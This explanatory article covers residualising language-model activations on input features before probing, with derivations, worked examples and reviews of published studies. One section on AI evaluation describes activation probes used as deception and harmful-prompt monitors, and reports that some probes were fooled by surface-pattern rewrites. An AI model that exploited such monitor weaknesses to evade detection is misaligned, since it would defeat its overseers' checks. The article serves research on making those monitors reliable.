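# Residualising hidden activations on input features to test what they predict beyond the inputs

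## What probing measures, and why input features must be removed

Residualising hidden activations is a statistical test of whether a neural network's internal state predicts something that simple features of its input do not. A researcher works out how much of the internal state those features account for, subtracts that part, and checks whether the remainder still predicts the quantity of interest. Brain scientists used the procedure on scans long before researchers began applying it to language models and networks trained on scientific data.

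In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a small language model 444 programming tasks and recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt, before it had written any code. A simple classifier used that state to predict whether the code would pass its tests. Given one task the model would solve and one it would fail, the classifier ranked the pair correctly about 88 times in 100. But prompt length alone ranks such a pair correctly about 66 times in 100. A longer prompt may well describe a harder task, and the model's state very probably reflects the prompt's length, so the classifier could have been relying partly on length. Di Cicco subtracted the effect of length and found that most of the signal remained, which the original score could not have shown.

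### Activations, probes and scores

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each position in the text. These lists are its hidden activations (H). The model in the code study has 36 layers, and each list contains 2,560 numbers. A prompt of 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) therefore yields 18,000 lists. The classifier used one list per prompt.

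The full input is everything the network receives before it computes the activations. For a chat model, that includes the system instructions, the user's question, the formatting markers and any text the model has already written. The input features (X) are the description of that input that the researcher chooses to remove, and they usually capture far less than the whole. For a 500-token prompt about sorting, X might be just the token count, 500, or a few word counts, such as 3 for "sort", 5 for "list" and 0 for "graph". Many studies use TF-IDF, which weights each word's count by how rare the word is across the collection, and some use embeddings, which are vectors that a separate text model assigns to whole sentences.

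Input features may omit part of the input, and this is easy to overlook. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to act or hold back, compares activation classifiers with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompt. The activation classifiers do only modestly better before the model writes out its reasoning, but much better afterwards. By then the full input includes the written reasoning, which the TF-IDF classifier never received, so the activation classifiers' extra information may come from that text.

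A probe is a simple model trained to predict some target (Y) from a frozen network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without changing the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. With activations (2, −1), weights (0.5, 1) and a constant of 0.2, the result is 0.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.55.

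Only scores on held-out examples, those the probe did not train on, count for anything. A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples perfectly whatever their labels. Two scores recur:

- **R²**, for a numerical target, is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. If guessing the mean leaves a total squared error of 10 and the probe leaves 4, R² is 0.6. If the probe leaves 12, R² is −0.2, which happens often enough on held-out data.
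- **AUC**, for a yes-or-no target, is the share of pairs (one positive, one negative) that the probe ranks the right way round. Suppose it gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two programs that pass and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that fail. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.75. Coin-flipping gives 0.5.

Both scores measure how well the probe predicts. Neither carries any trace of where the predictive information came from.

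### Two kinds of target

Some probes predict a fact about the world and others predict the model's own output. Activations can predict the fact even when the output is unrelated to it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. This probe predicted validity, which is a fact about the argument. A probe for the model's output would have had nothing to predict, because the answer never varied.

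Whether a model's answer is correct lies between the two, since it depends on what the model writes and also on what is true.

A probe can score higher on one of two targets even when the activations add less to what input features predict about that target. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed activations recorded before any answer for two properties of the same mathematics problems: how hard human students found them, and how often the model solved them. The probes' predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87 and with the model's success rate at 0.40 to 0.64. TF-IDF features of the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate. The probes therefore improved on the TF-IDF baseline by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success rate. A difference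 between two correlations is a crude measure, but the improvement was larger for the model's success rate in all five model configurations tested.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar split when asking small models factual questions. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best of four text-based baselines by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A probe for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers beat its best baseline by 7.4 points. Kazei argues that refusing is a decision the model makes, so the late activations that produce it must encode it, whereas correctness is a relation between the output and the world that the model need not represent.

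That is sensible, but it does not always hold. On Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal margin on the same questions was 2.2 points, within the noise, while the correctness margin on PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, was about 25 points. The kind of target does not determine how much the activations will add, though it does determine which causal conclusions the researcher can draw.

### Confounders and mediators

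A diagram of the setup has three boxes in a row, with the input on the left, the activations in the middle and the target on the right. An arrow runs from the input to the activations, because the network computes the activations from the input.

Now add an arrow that arches over the middle box, straight from the input to the target. The input is then a confounder, a common cause of activations and target that makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Take the arch away and draw an arrow from the activations to the target instead. The activations are then a mediator: the input affects the target by way of them. Both arrows can exist at once, and a probe can score equally well on any of these diagrams. (Prompt length in the code study is probably not a cause of failure in its own right. It stands in for difficulty, and the statistics treat it the same way.)

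If the target is a fact that the model does not influence, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the activations cannot cause it. If the target is the model's own output, the activations may well cause it, since the network has to produce its output through activations somewhere. But a probe usually uses activations from one layer at one position, and the relevant computation may happen elsewhere.

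Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition. The other three concern how the system uses the information, and removing input features does not help a probe test them. Removal addresses the possibility that the probe's success comes from input features, but only for the features the researcher thought to remove.

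### The method and where it comes from

The researcher fits a regression that predicts each activation from the chosen input features alone, then subtracts the predictions from the actual activations to get the residual activations, R = H − Ĥ(X). The researcher then trains a probe on R and tests it on held-out examples to see whether the residuals still predict the target.

A simpler way to control for a single feature is matching, which compares only texts with similar values of that feature. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses one model's activations to detect unsupported claims in text written by another. Response length alone reached an AUC of 0.664. When responses were compared only with others in the same tenth of the length distribution, the probe's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its performance. Matching becomes impractical with thousands of word counts, because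 almost no two texts fall in the same band on all of them. Regression can still be used, but it assumes a form for the relationship.

The underlying idea is about a century old. Statisticians compute a partial correlation by regressing two variables on a third and correlating what is left of each:

r(H,Y | X) = [r(H,Y) − r(H,X) · r(X,Y)] / √[(1 − r(H,X)²)(1 − r(X,Y)²)]

Suppose one activation correlates at 0.5 with failure on a coding task and at 0.8 with prompt length, and prompt length correlates at 0.6 with failure. The partial correlation between the activation and failure, controlling for length, has a numerator of 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 and a denominator of 0.48. Controlling for length therefore reduces the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.04. The probing method residualises the activations but not the target, which gives the semipartial correlation, about 0.03 in this example.

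The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers analyse many measurements at once. A classifier that distinguishes patients from healthy volunteers by their scans may be detecting that the patients are older or moved more in the scanner. Researchers therefore use confound regression: they regress the signal at each brain location on age, head movement and similar nuisance variables, then train the classifier on the residuals. The same procedure works for hidden activations, with activations in place of brain locations.

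Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe on a language model's activations can label nouns and verbs rather well just by identifying the word, even if the activations encode no grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes could do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising words. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a gap of 26.0 points. On the next layer, it scored slightly lower on real parts of speech, at 96.6%, but the gap widened to 31.4 points. The first layer's higher raw score may only reflect that word identity is easier to recover there.

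This left open how much information the activations hold beyond the word itself. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured this by giving the probe the word's context-free embedding alongside the activations, then subtracting the score from probing the embedding alone. Ordinary probing of the language model RoBERTa had shown part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word faded, while the rest persisted. Residualising addresses the same question but subtracts from the activations themselves instead of from the probe's score.

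### What is at stake for AI evaluation

Developers and researchers propose probes as detectors of falsehood, deception, error and misuse, and a Google team has added them to production deployments of its Gemini models (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Probes are attractive because they could detect things the text does not show. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that separate true denials from false ones with identical wording. A probe that only recovers what is in the text may still be worth running, because the model already computes the activations when it responds, while having a second language model read the transcript takes extra compute. But such a probe is a text classifier, and its developers should expect it to fail where text classifiers fail.

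*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) documents that failure in probes that detect harmful prompts. The probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets as the training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly scored above 95%. Similar scores do not prove that the probes and the classifier rely on the same features, so the researchers rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence pattern. For example, they turned a request to make a bomb into one to make bread. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten prompts as harmful, so their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions to break the pattern, accuracy rose back above 80%.

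Simple text features have also come close to or beaten activation probes in other detectors. For flattering or overly agreeable answers, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a TF-IDF classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another. Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions instead of judging them. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better (0.947) than the activations of their 4-billion-parameter model (0.818). These models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are visible in the text.

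In other studies, probes on activations clearly outperform classifiers that use only the input text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on the study's synthetic data did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation sets. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the kind of capability a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers built on word sequences or sentence embeddings.

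## How hidden activations are regressed on input features and the residual is probed

Residualising uses two models in turn: a first-stage regression from input features to activations, then a probe on the residuals.

### The procedure

For an example with input features x and activations h, the first stage assumes

h = a + Bx + r

where r is the residual. With d activations and k features, B is a table of d × k slopes and a is a list of d intercepts. The researcher then:

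1. splits the examples into a training part and a test part;
2. fits a and B on the training part by least squares;
3. computes r = h − a − Bx for every example, training and test alike, with the same a and B;
4. trains the probe to predict the target from the training residuals;
5. scores the probe on the test residuals.

The target is not used until step 4, so the first-stage regression can be fitted on unlabelled text. The test examples influence neither the regression nor the probe.

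This example uses one activation and one feature, prompt length in hundreds of tokens. Least squares on the four training prompts below gives a = −0.5 and B = 1.4.

| Length | Activation | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.7 | −1.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

If a test prompt has 500 tokens and an activation of 5, the regression predicts 6.5, so the residual is −1.5. The activation is higher than three of the four in the table, but it is low for such a long prompt. The probe receives only the residual, which measures how far the activation is from the value predicted for that length.

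The general formula for the slopes is

B = S_HX · S_XX⁻¹

where S_HX holds the covariance of each activation with each feature, and S_XX holds the covariances of the features with one another. The intercepts are a = h̄ − Bx̄, with bars for training means. In the example, the covariance between activation and length is 1.75 and the variance of length is 1.25, which gives the slope of 1.4. It makes no difference whether the researcher fits all the activations together or one at a time, since each row of B depends on only one activation.

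The covariance between the residuals and the features follows in one line:

Cov(R, X) = S_HX − B · S_XX = S_HX − S_HX · S_XX⁻¹ · S_XX = 0

This can be checked in the table, where the lengths differ from their mean by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the residuals gives −0.15, −0.35, −0.85 and 1.35, which sum to zero. The result is exact on the data used to fit B but only approximate on test data, and the approximation is worse when there are many features and few training examples.

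### What zero covariance guarantees

A linear regression predicting prompt length from the residuals will have slopes of zero, so it will predict the mean length for every prompt. Any weighted sum of the residuals, including a linear probe's output before the logistic step, will also have no linear correlation with length, whatever target the probe was trained on.

For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the prompt contains code, zero covariance means that the average activations are identical in the two groups. When these averages are identical, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower expected loss than is possible by giving every example the same score. This theorem about linear erasure holds for every convex loss, including the log loss that logistic regression minimises.

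Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss of a linear score within each group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Both groups have the same average activations, so they also have the same average score. A classifier that gives everyone that score therefore does at least as well.

The guarantee concerns expected loss, but probing studies often report AUC, which depends only on ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUC above or below 0.5 even when the group means are equal. Suppose four prompts with code have residuals of −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four prompts without code all have residuals of 0. Both groups average zero, but the prompt without code has the higher residual in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the negated residual separates the groups with an AUC of 0.75. A researcher who checks the removal by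 AUC may therefore still detect the feature when its covariance with the residual is exactly zero.

Nonlinear predictors can recover much more about the input features from the residual. For example, if short prompts have residuals of −1 and 1, and long prompts have residuals of −3 and 3, the residual has zero covariance with length, but its absolute value always identifies the long prompts. A small neural network could learn to use this, but a linear probe trained on this one activation by minimising log loss could not, which is one good reason to pair a linear first stage with a linear probe.

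### Residualising as concept erasure

The theorem comes from work on concept erasure, which aims to delete one property from a model's representations while disturbing the rest as little as possible. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this by learning a fixed transformation from labelled examples, which it can then apply to unlabelled activations. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction, meaning one weighted combination of the activations.

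If the researcher does know the label of every example, a smaller change is enough. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post from the research group behind the method, derives the smallest change to the activations that brings their covariance with the concept to zero:

h′ = h − S_HX · S_XX⁺ · (x − x̄)

The superscript plus marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and still works when some features duplicate others. h′ equals the least-squares residual, except that the formula leaves the mean activations in place. In the argument for this, each activation is a vector and the features form a plane. Least-squares regression computes the activation's projection onto that plane, and subtracting the projection gives the nearest point to the activation that is uncorrelated with the features. For a yes-or-no concept with groups of equal size, the formula moves each group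 half the distance towards the other. If prompts with code average 5 on some activation and prompts without code average 3, every prompt with code loses 1 and every other prompt gains 1.

Residualising is usually the better choice for this test because the researcher computes the input features from the input, so they are always known. It also works with more features. LEACE can remove up to one direction per feature, so with thousands of word counts it might remove all 2,560 directions in a model like Di Cicco's. Residualising subtracts only the predicted part of the activations, which leaves something to probe unless the prediction is perfect.

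LEACE's output depends only on the activations, so it can't contain more information about the feature than they did. The residual can, however, because the subtraction also uses the feature's value. EleutherAI warns that the feature may therefore be easier for nonlinear models to extract afterwards. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the feature better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI suggests that the method is most useful on the activations of a frozen model, which can't adapt to these traces of the feature. But a probe trained on the residuals can learn to use them. This risk, called confound leakage, is greatest for nonlinear probes.

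### Choosing the features and the regression

A scalar feature such as length adds one slope per activation, which a few hundred examples can estimate well. An embedding or a TF-IDF vector describes far more of the input but adds hundreds or thousands of slopes per activation. Once there are as many features (counting the intercept) as training examples, least squares can usually fit the training activations exactly, which makes all the training residuals zero and leaves the probe nothing to learn from.

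The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large slopes:

B = S_HX · (S_XX + λI)⁻¹

The ridge penalty makes the slopes more stable, but the covariance between residuals and features becomes λB instead of zero. In the four-prompt example, λ = 0.5 lowers the slope from 1.4 to 1.0 and leaves a covariance of 0.5 between the residual and length, compared with 1.75 between the original activation and length. A heavily penalised first stage can leave much of the feature in the residual, where even a linear probe can use it. Anyone using ridge should at least check how well the residuals still predict the features.

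A linear first stage removes only the linear part of the relationship between activations and input features. If an activation rises with length up to 300 tokens and then levels off, the fitted line will be too low in the middle and too high at the ends, and the residual will still vary with length. The simplest fix is to add the square or logarithm of length, or a set of length bands, as extra features. The regression is still linear in its coefficients, so the formulas above still apply.

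A researcher can also replace Bx with a flexible function f(x), such as a set of decision trees or a small neural network. If f(x) equals the true average activation at every value of x, the residual is uncorrelated with every function of length, including its square and logarithm. The spread of the residuals may still depend on length, as in the example of −1 and 1 against −3 and 3, so even a perfect f does not guarantee independence. A flexible function can also fit the noise in its training examples, which makes their residuals artificially small. Cross-fitting addresses this by computing each residual with a regression fitted on other examples.

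### Removing prompt length from a code model's activations

Di Cicco's study of code correctness uses almost the simplest version of the method, with the number of tokens in the prompt as the only input feature. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of easy, medium and hard problems, and solved 178 (40.1%) at the first attempt.

Di Cicco randomly split the tasks 50 times, each time into about 355 training tasks and 89 test tasks. For each of the 2,560 activations, Di Cicco fitted a separate least-squares regression on prompt length using the training tasks, then subtracted its predictions from the activations in both sets. Using only the training tasks to fit each step, Di Cicco then scaled the residuals to the same variance, reduced them to the combinations that hold 95% of the variance, and trained a logistic regression on the result. Di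 Cicco chose the layer (from the last eight) and the strength of the logistic regression's penalty by separate cross-validation within the training set, so no test task influenced those choices.

| Predictor | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original activations | 0.881 |
| Probe on the residuals | 0.842 |
| Logistic regression on prompt length | 0.657 |

Removing length lowered the probe's score by 0.039, to 0.842. The first stage was linear, so some information about length probably survived in the residuals, but it cannot explain that score. Di Cicco also predicted success from length alone with a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network, and none of them ranked the tasks well enough to score above 0.657.

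It is much less clear what produces the part of the signal that survives. Di Cicco calls it "genuinely the representation's own", which claims too much. The residuals contain everything in the activations that does not vary linearly with prompt length, including the topic, the vocabulary and any sign of how hard the problem is. LiveCodeBench's three difficulty levels presumably predict success quite well, and many hard problems are no longer than easy ones, so a probe that had only learned to detect difficult-sounding problems could keep most of its score after this test. Regressing out the difficulty labels and word counts as well would have been a much stricter test, though with 355 training tasks the word counts would have needed a strong regularisation penalty.

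### Two uses in brain research

Neuroscientists have used the same subtraction to learn which parts of a language model's activations resemble brain activity. They record brain activity while people read or listen to text, run the same text through a model, and fit a regression from the activations to the recordings. The target Y is now the brain signal, and the score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured signals on held-out stretches of text.

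A model's activations for a word contain a great deal of information about that word alone. Even if they predict a brain region's response, the region may respond only to individual words and not to how they combine. Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition*, therefore regressed contextual embeddings (activations that reflect the surrounding text) on embeddings of the individual words. They called the residual "supra-word meaning". For example, "cold feet" can mean reluctance, which neither word means alone.

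Using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, Toneva and colleagues found that the brain regions thought to process the meaning of single words also held supra-word meaning. They could not detect it with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neurons firing together. They suggest that the brain may maintain composed meaning through a mechanism other than synchronised firing. The fMRI result rules out the most mundane explanation, that the subtraction had left nothing useful for prediction. But the two methods differ in noise and timing as well as in what they measure, so the MEG result is weaker evidence than the fMRI one.

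He, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Far from the Shallow*, repeated the subtraction at several depths of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, to separate vocabulary, grammar, meaning and reasoning. They first used probes to find the layer at which each ability stops improving. The probes had to choose between sentences such as "An oven can heat food" and "A refrigerator can heat food". The reasoning version replaced the familiar nouns with invented words that the text had just defined. Accuracy levelled off at layer 6 for grammar, layer 20 for meaning and layer 30 for reasoning. The researchers then computed:

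- the grammar residual, which is layer 6 minus its prediction from layer 0;
- the meaning residual, which is layer 20 minus its prediction from layer 6;
- the reasoning residual, which is layer 30 minus its prediction from layer 20.

Layer 0 itself served as the vocabulary embedding.

The features here are the model's own earlier activations, 5,120 at each layer, so each regression has about 26 million slopes. The podcast episode that the patients heard was only 30 minutes long, too short for a stable fit. The first stage needs no targets, so He and colleagues fitted it by ridge regression on 16 episodes of the same series (about 160,000 tokens), including the one the patients heard.

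They checked the result in two ways. First, they measured cosine similarity, which is how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel, ignoring sign. It averaged 0.751 between the layers for meaning and reasoning, but no pair of the final embeddings exceeded 0.045. Second, they retrained the original probes on the residuals. For each residual, the probe for its own task was roughly as accurate as it had been on the full layer, while the probes for simpler tasks were less accurate. For example, accuracy on the grammar task fell by 36.8% on the reasoning residual.

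The separation was incomplete, though. On the meaning task, where guessing gives 0.5, the reasoning residual still scored 0.605. A model that only counts words scores 0.665 there, so He and colleagues attribute the leftover accuracy to simple vocabulary cues. They may be right, but the subtraction was meant to remove vocabulary too. Each stage subtracted only the layer just below it, on the assumption that this layer still held everything from earlier layers, and the ridge penalty would have left some covariance anyway.

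The recordings came from electrodes on or in the brains of nine patients. Every regression also included the timing of words and syllables, to account for responses to sound alone. The grammar signal peaked slightly before each word began, while the reasoning signal peaked about 362 milliseconds after the word began and extended to visual areas outside the usual language regions. Vocabulary and grammar produced the strongest correlations. A regression on the full activations mostly reflected those two and hid the slower signals, which the subtraction revealed.

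It is unclear whether the part of the residual that predicts the visual areas reflects reasoning. The residual contains everything in layer 30 that a linear map from layer 20 cannot predict, and a model does many things in those ten layers, including preparing to predict the next word. The probe on invented words shows that the residual includes information useful for one kind of inference, but not that this information is what predicts the visual areas.

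### What the first stage shows on its own

The first-stage regression is informative even before anyone trains a probe on its residuals. Its R² on held-out data is the share of the activations' variance that the input features explain, and 1 − R² is the share left in the residual. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) base their method on this unexplained share. They call the regression an encoding probe because it predicts activations from features, and they call the usual kind of probe a decoding probe. To measure what a set of features contributes, they fit the regression with and without that set and compare the unexplained variance.

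Regressing activations on input features shows which features account for more of the variance. Ordinary probes can't show this, because information can be easy to decode while accounting for little of the variance. In the speech model wav2vec2, a decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound being uttered with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But when Shen and colleagues predicted the activations from features, leaving out the features for speech sounds increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out speaker identity did.

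They found a starker case in a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, the full set of features explained almost all the variance, and the features other than speaker identity explained almost none. Yet a decoding probe could identify speech sounds from those layers with accuracy well above baseline. Speaker identity barely predicts which sound is being made, so this information must lie mostly in the small share of variance that speaker identity leaves unexplained. Residualising these layers on speaker identity would therefore remove nearly all the variance, but a probe on the residual could still identify speech sounds.

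First-stage R² is thus a poor guide to how well the probe on the residuals will do. A feature can explain 95% of the variance in the activations without carrying any of the information about the target, or explain 1% and carry all of it. R² does show how much of the variance the subtraction removed, but Di Cicco does not report it, so it is unclear how much of the variance in the 2,560 activations length explained. If length explained very little, the residuals were nearly the same as the original activations, and a probe on them should score about as well.

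Shen and colleagues also used their method to test whether a language model encodes grammar beyond what the words themselves reveal. In BERT, an early text model, leaving grammatical features out of the regression increased the unexplained variance, even with word embeddings included. They conclude that grammar contributes independently. However, the embeddings predicted a word's part of speech with only 62.8% accuracy, even though the word itself usually determines it. Some of what the grammatical features added may therefore be information about word identity that the embeddings lacked.

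The size and encoding of a feature set also affect how much of the activations it explains. Compressing the 100-dimensional word embeddings to 25 dimensions reduced their contribution to predicting wav2vec2's activations to about 57% of its original value, and compressing them to 10 dimensions reduced it to about 29%. Probabilities for each possible speech sound explained more of the activations than a single label for the most likely one. Two researchers who both report residualising out "the words" or "the sounds" may therefore have subtracted very different amounts.

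## What the differences between probe scores measure

A score on the residuals means little without another score to compare it with. S(H) is the score of a probe on the activations, S(R) is the score of a probe on the residuals, S(X) is the score of the input-only baseline, and S(X, H) is the score of a predictor that receives both the features and the activations. S(0) is the score of a predictor with no information, which is 0 for R² and 0.5 for AUC. Papers report four easily confused differences between these scores.

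| Name | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-to-residual drop | S(H) − S(R) | How much does the probe lose when it can't use the part of the activations that the features predict? |
| Residual gain | S(R) − S(0) | Do the residuals predict the target at all? |
| Baseline difference | S(H) − S(X) | Which predicts the target better alone, the activations or the features? |
| Conditional gain | S(X, H) − S(X) | How much do the activations improve a prediction that already uses the features? |

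The conditional gain measures what activations predict beyond the input features, whereas residualising measures the residual gain. The two are equal for linear least squares, which is the main justification for the method, but they differ for most other predictors.

### The least-squares identity

Suppose the score is R² and every regression is ordinary least squares with an intercept, scored on the data it was fitted to. Then

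R²(Y on X and H) − R²(Y on X) = R²(Y on R)

The left side is the conditional gain and the right side is the residual gain. The proof takes three steps.

1. Because H = a + BX + R, any weighted sum of X and H is also a weighted sum of X and R, up to a constant, and the reverse holds too. The best linear predictor of Y from X and H is therefore also the best one from X and R.
2. Least squares picks slopes that leave the error uncorrelated with every predictor. Since X and R are uncorrelated with each other, adding R to the regression does not change the slopes on X, and adding X does not change the slopes on R.
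3. The joint prediction is therefore the prediction from X plus the prediction from R. These two are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Dividing by the variance of Y turns each variance into an R², which gives R²(Y on X and H) = R²(Y on X) + R²(Y on R).

This is closely related to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem in econometrics, which states that regressing Y on R alone gives the same slopes as those for H in the joint regression. The method can therefore residualise the activations and leave the target as it is.

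### A worked example

Take one feature, one activation and one numerical target, all scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The target correlates at 0.6 with the feature and at 0.5 with the activation, and the feature and the activation correlate at 0.3.

Alone, the feature has an R² of 0.6² = 0.36 and the activation has 0.5² = 0.25. The first-stage slope is 0.3, so the residual is R = H − 0.3X. Its variance is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and its covariance with the target is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, so

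R²(Y on R) = 0.32² / 0.91 = 0.113

The standard formula for two predictors gives the joint score:

R²(Y on X and H) = (0.36 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.91 = 0.473

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline difference | 0.25 − 0.36 | −0.110 |
| Conditional gain | 0.473 − 0.36 | 0.113 |
| Residual gain | 0.113 − 0 | 0.113 |
| Raw-to-residual drop | 0.25 − 0.113 | 0.137 |

A researcher who reported only the baseline difference would correctly conclude that the activation predicted less well than the feature, but might also wrongly conclude that it added nothing. The baseline difference equals what the activation adds to the feature (0.113) minus what the feature adds to the activation (0.473 − 0.25 = 0.223), so anything that only the feature predicts lowers it. The gaps over TF-IDF that Lugoloobi and colleagues found for mathematics problems and Kazei's margins over text-based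 baselines are both baseline differences.

With ideal predictors, the baseline difference cannot exceed the conditional gain, because a predictor given both the features and the activations does not have to use the features. A positive baseline difference is therefore evidence that the activations add predictive information beyond the features, but a negative one, as here, does not show whether they do.

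The drop in score from the raw to the residualised activation measures how much predictive information the activation shares with the feature. By the identity, it equals S(H) + S(X) − S(X, H), or 0.25 + 0.36 − 0.473 = 0.137, and swapping the feature and the activation would not change it. A small drop shows that the two share little predictive information, but not how much either has.

Residualising can even raise a probe's score. Suppose an activation correlates at 0.5 with the target and at 0.6 with prompt length, which is unrelated to the target. Length is then noise in the activation, and subtracting it raises R² from 0.25 to 0.25 / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.39.

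### Partial R²

Partial R² divides the conditional gain by the share of the target's variance that the features leave unexplained:

partial R² = [R²(Y on X and H) − R²(Y on X)] / [1 − R²(Y on X)]

The conditional gain is the share of the target's total variance that the activation explains beyond the input features. Partial R² is the share it explains of the variance that the input features leave unexplained. In the example, partial R² is 0.113 / 0.64 = 0.176. The conditional gain is the square of the semipartial correlation, and partial R² is the square of the partial correlation. A researcher who residualises the target as well as the activation gets partial R².

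The two can differ widely when the features already explain most of the variance. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give the same formula but write it as ΔR², which is easy to mistake for a plain difference. Their regressions also run in the opposite direction, predicting activations from features. They trained a small transformer on sequences from three random processes and used three sets of features: which process had produced the sequence, the current token, and the model's output scores for the next token.

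The partial R² for the process was 0.03 to 0.05 in the first two layers, about 0.70 in the next two, and about 0.42 in the last. All three sets together explained between 92% and 97% of the variance at every layer. If J is the joint R² and p is the partial R², the plain gain in R² is p(1 − J)/(1 − p), so a partial R² of 0.42 corresponds here to a gain of only 0.02 to 0.06. Partial R² is a reasonable choice for comparing layers, which is how Yan and colleagues use it. But reading 0.42 as the share of the activations' variance that only the process explains would overstate that share by a factor of at least seven.

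### Where the identity fails

With a ridge penalty in the first stage, the residual gain includes some information that the features already supply. In the worked example, a penalty of λ = 0.5 lowers the first-stage slope from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the R² on the residual from 0.113 to 0.157, while the conditional gain stays at 0.113. As λ grows, the regression subtracts less, and the residual gain approaches the raw score of 0.25. The identity also no longer holds if the final probe is penalised, because predicting from X and R requires slopes of a different size than predicting from X and H.

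On test examples, the residuals and features are usually somewhat correlated by chance, and every regression has estimation error. The joint regression has more slopes to estimate than the baseline. Although it can never score lower than the baseline on its training data, it can do so on test data, which makes the held-out conditional gain negative.

**Nonlinear probes.** The proof relies on X and R being uncorrelated, which is enough only for linear predictors. In the earlier example, the residuals are −1 and 1 at one prompt length and −3 and 3 at the other. If the target is whether the prompt is long, a nonlinear probe on the residuals predicts it perfectly, but so does length, so the conditional gain is zero.

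The residual gain can also understate what the activations add to the input features. Let a feature and a residual each be −1 or 1 at random, and let the target be their product. Neither predicts the target alone, so the residual gain is zero, but together they determine it.

**Classification and AUC.** AUC has no equivalent of the rule that variances of uncorrelated quantities add. In the example below, a yes-or-no target is positive half the time. One feature and one residual are each normally distributed within each class, and their spreads and correlation are the same in both classes. The sizes below give the feature alone an AUC of 0.80 and the residual alone an AUC of 0.70.

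| Predictor | R² (target coded 0 or 1) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The R² values add up, as the identity requires, but the AUC values do not. The residual alone scores 0.20 above chance, yet adding it to the feature raises the AUC by only 0.07. The residual also has a lower AUC than the feature, even though it adds information.

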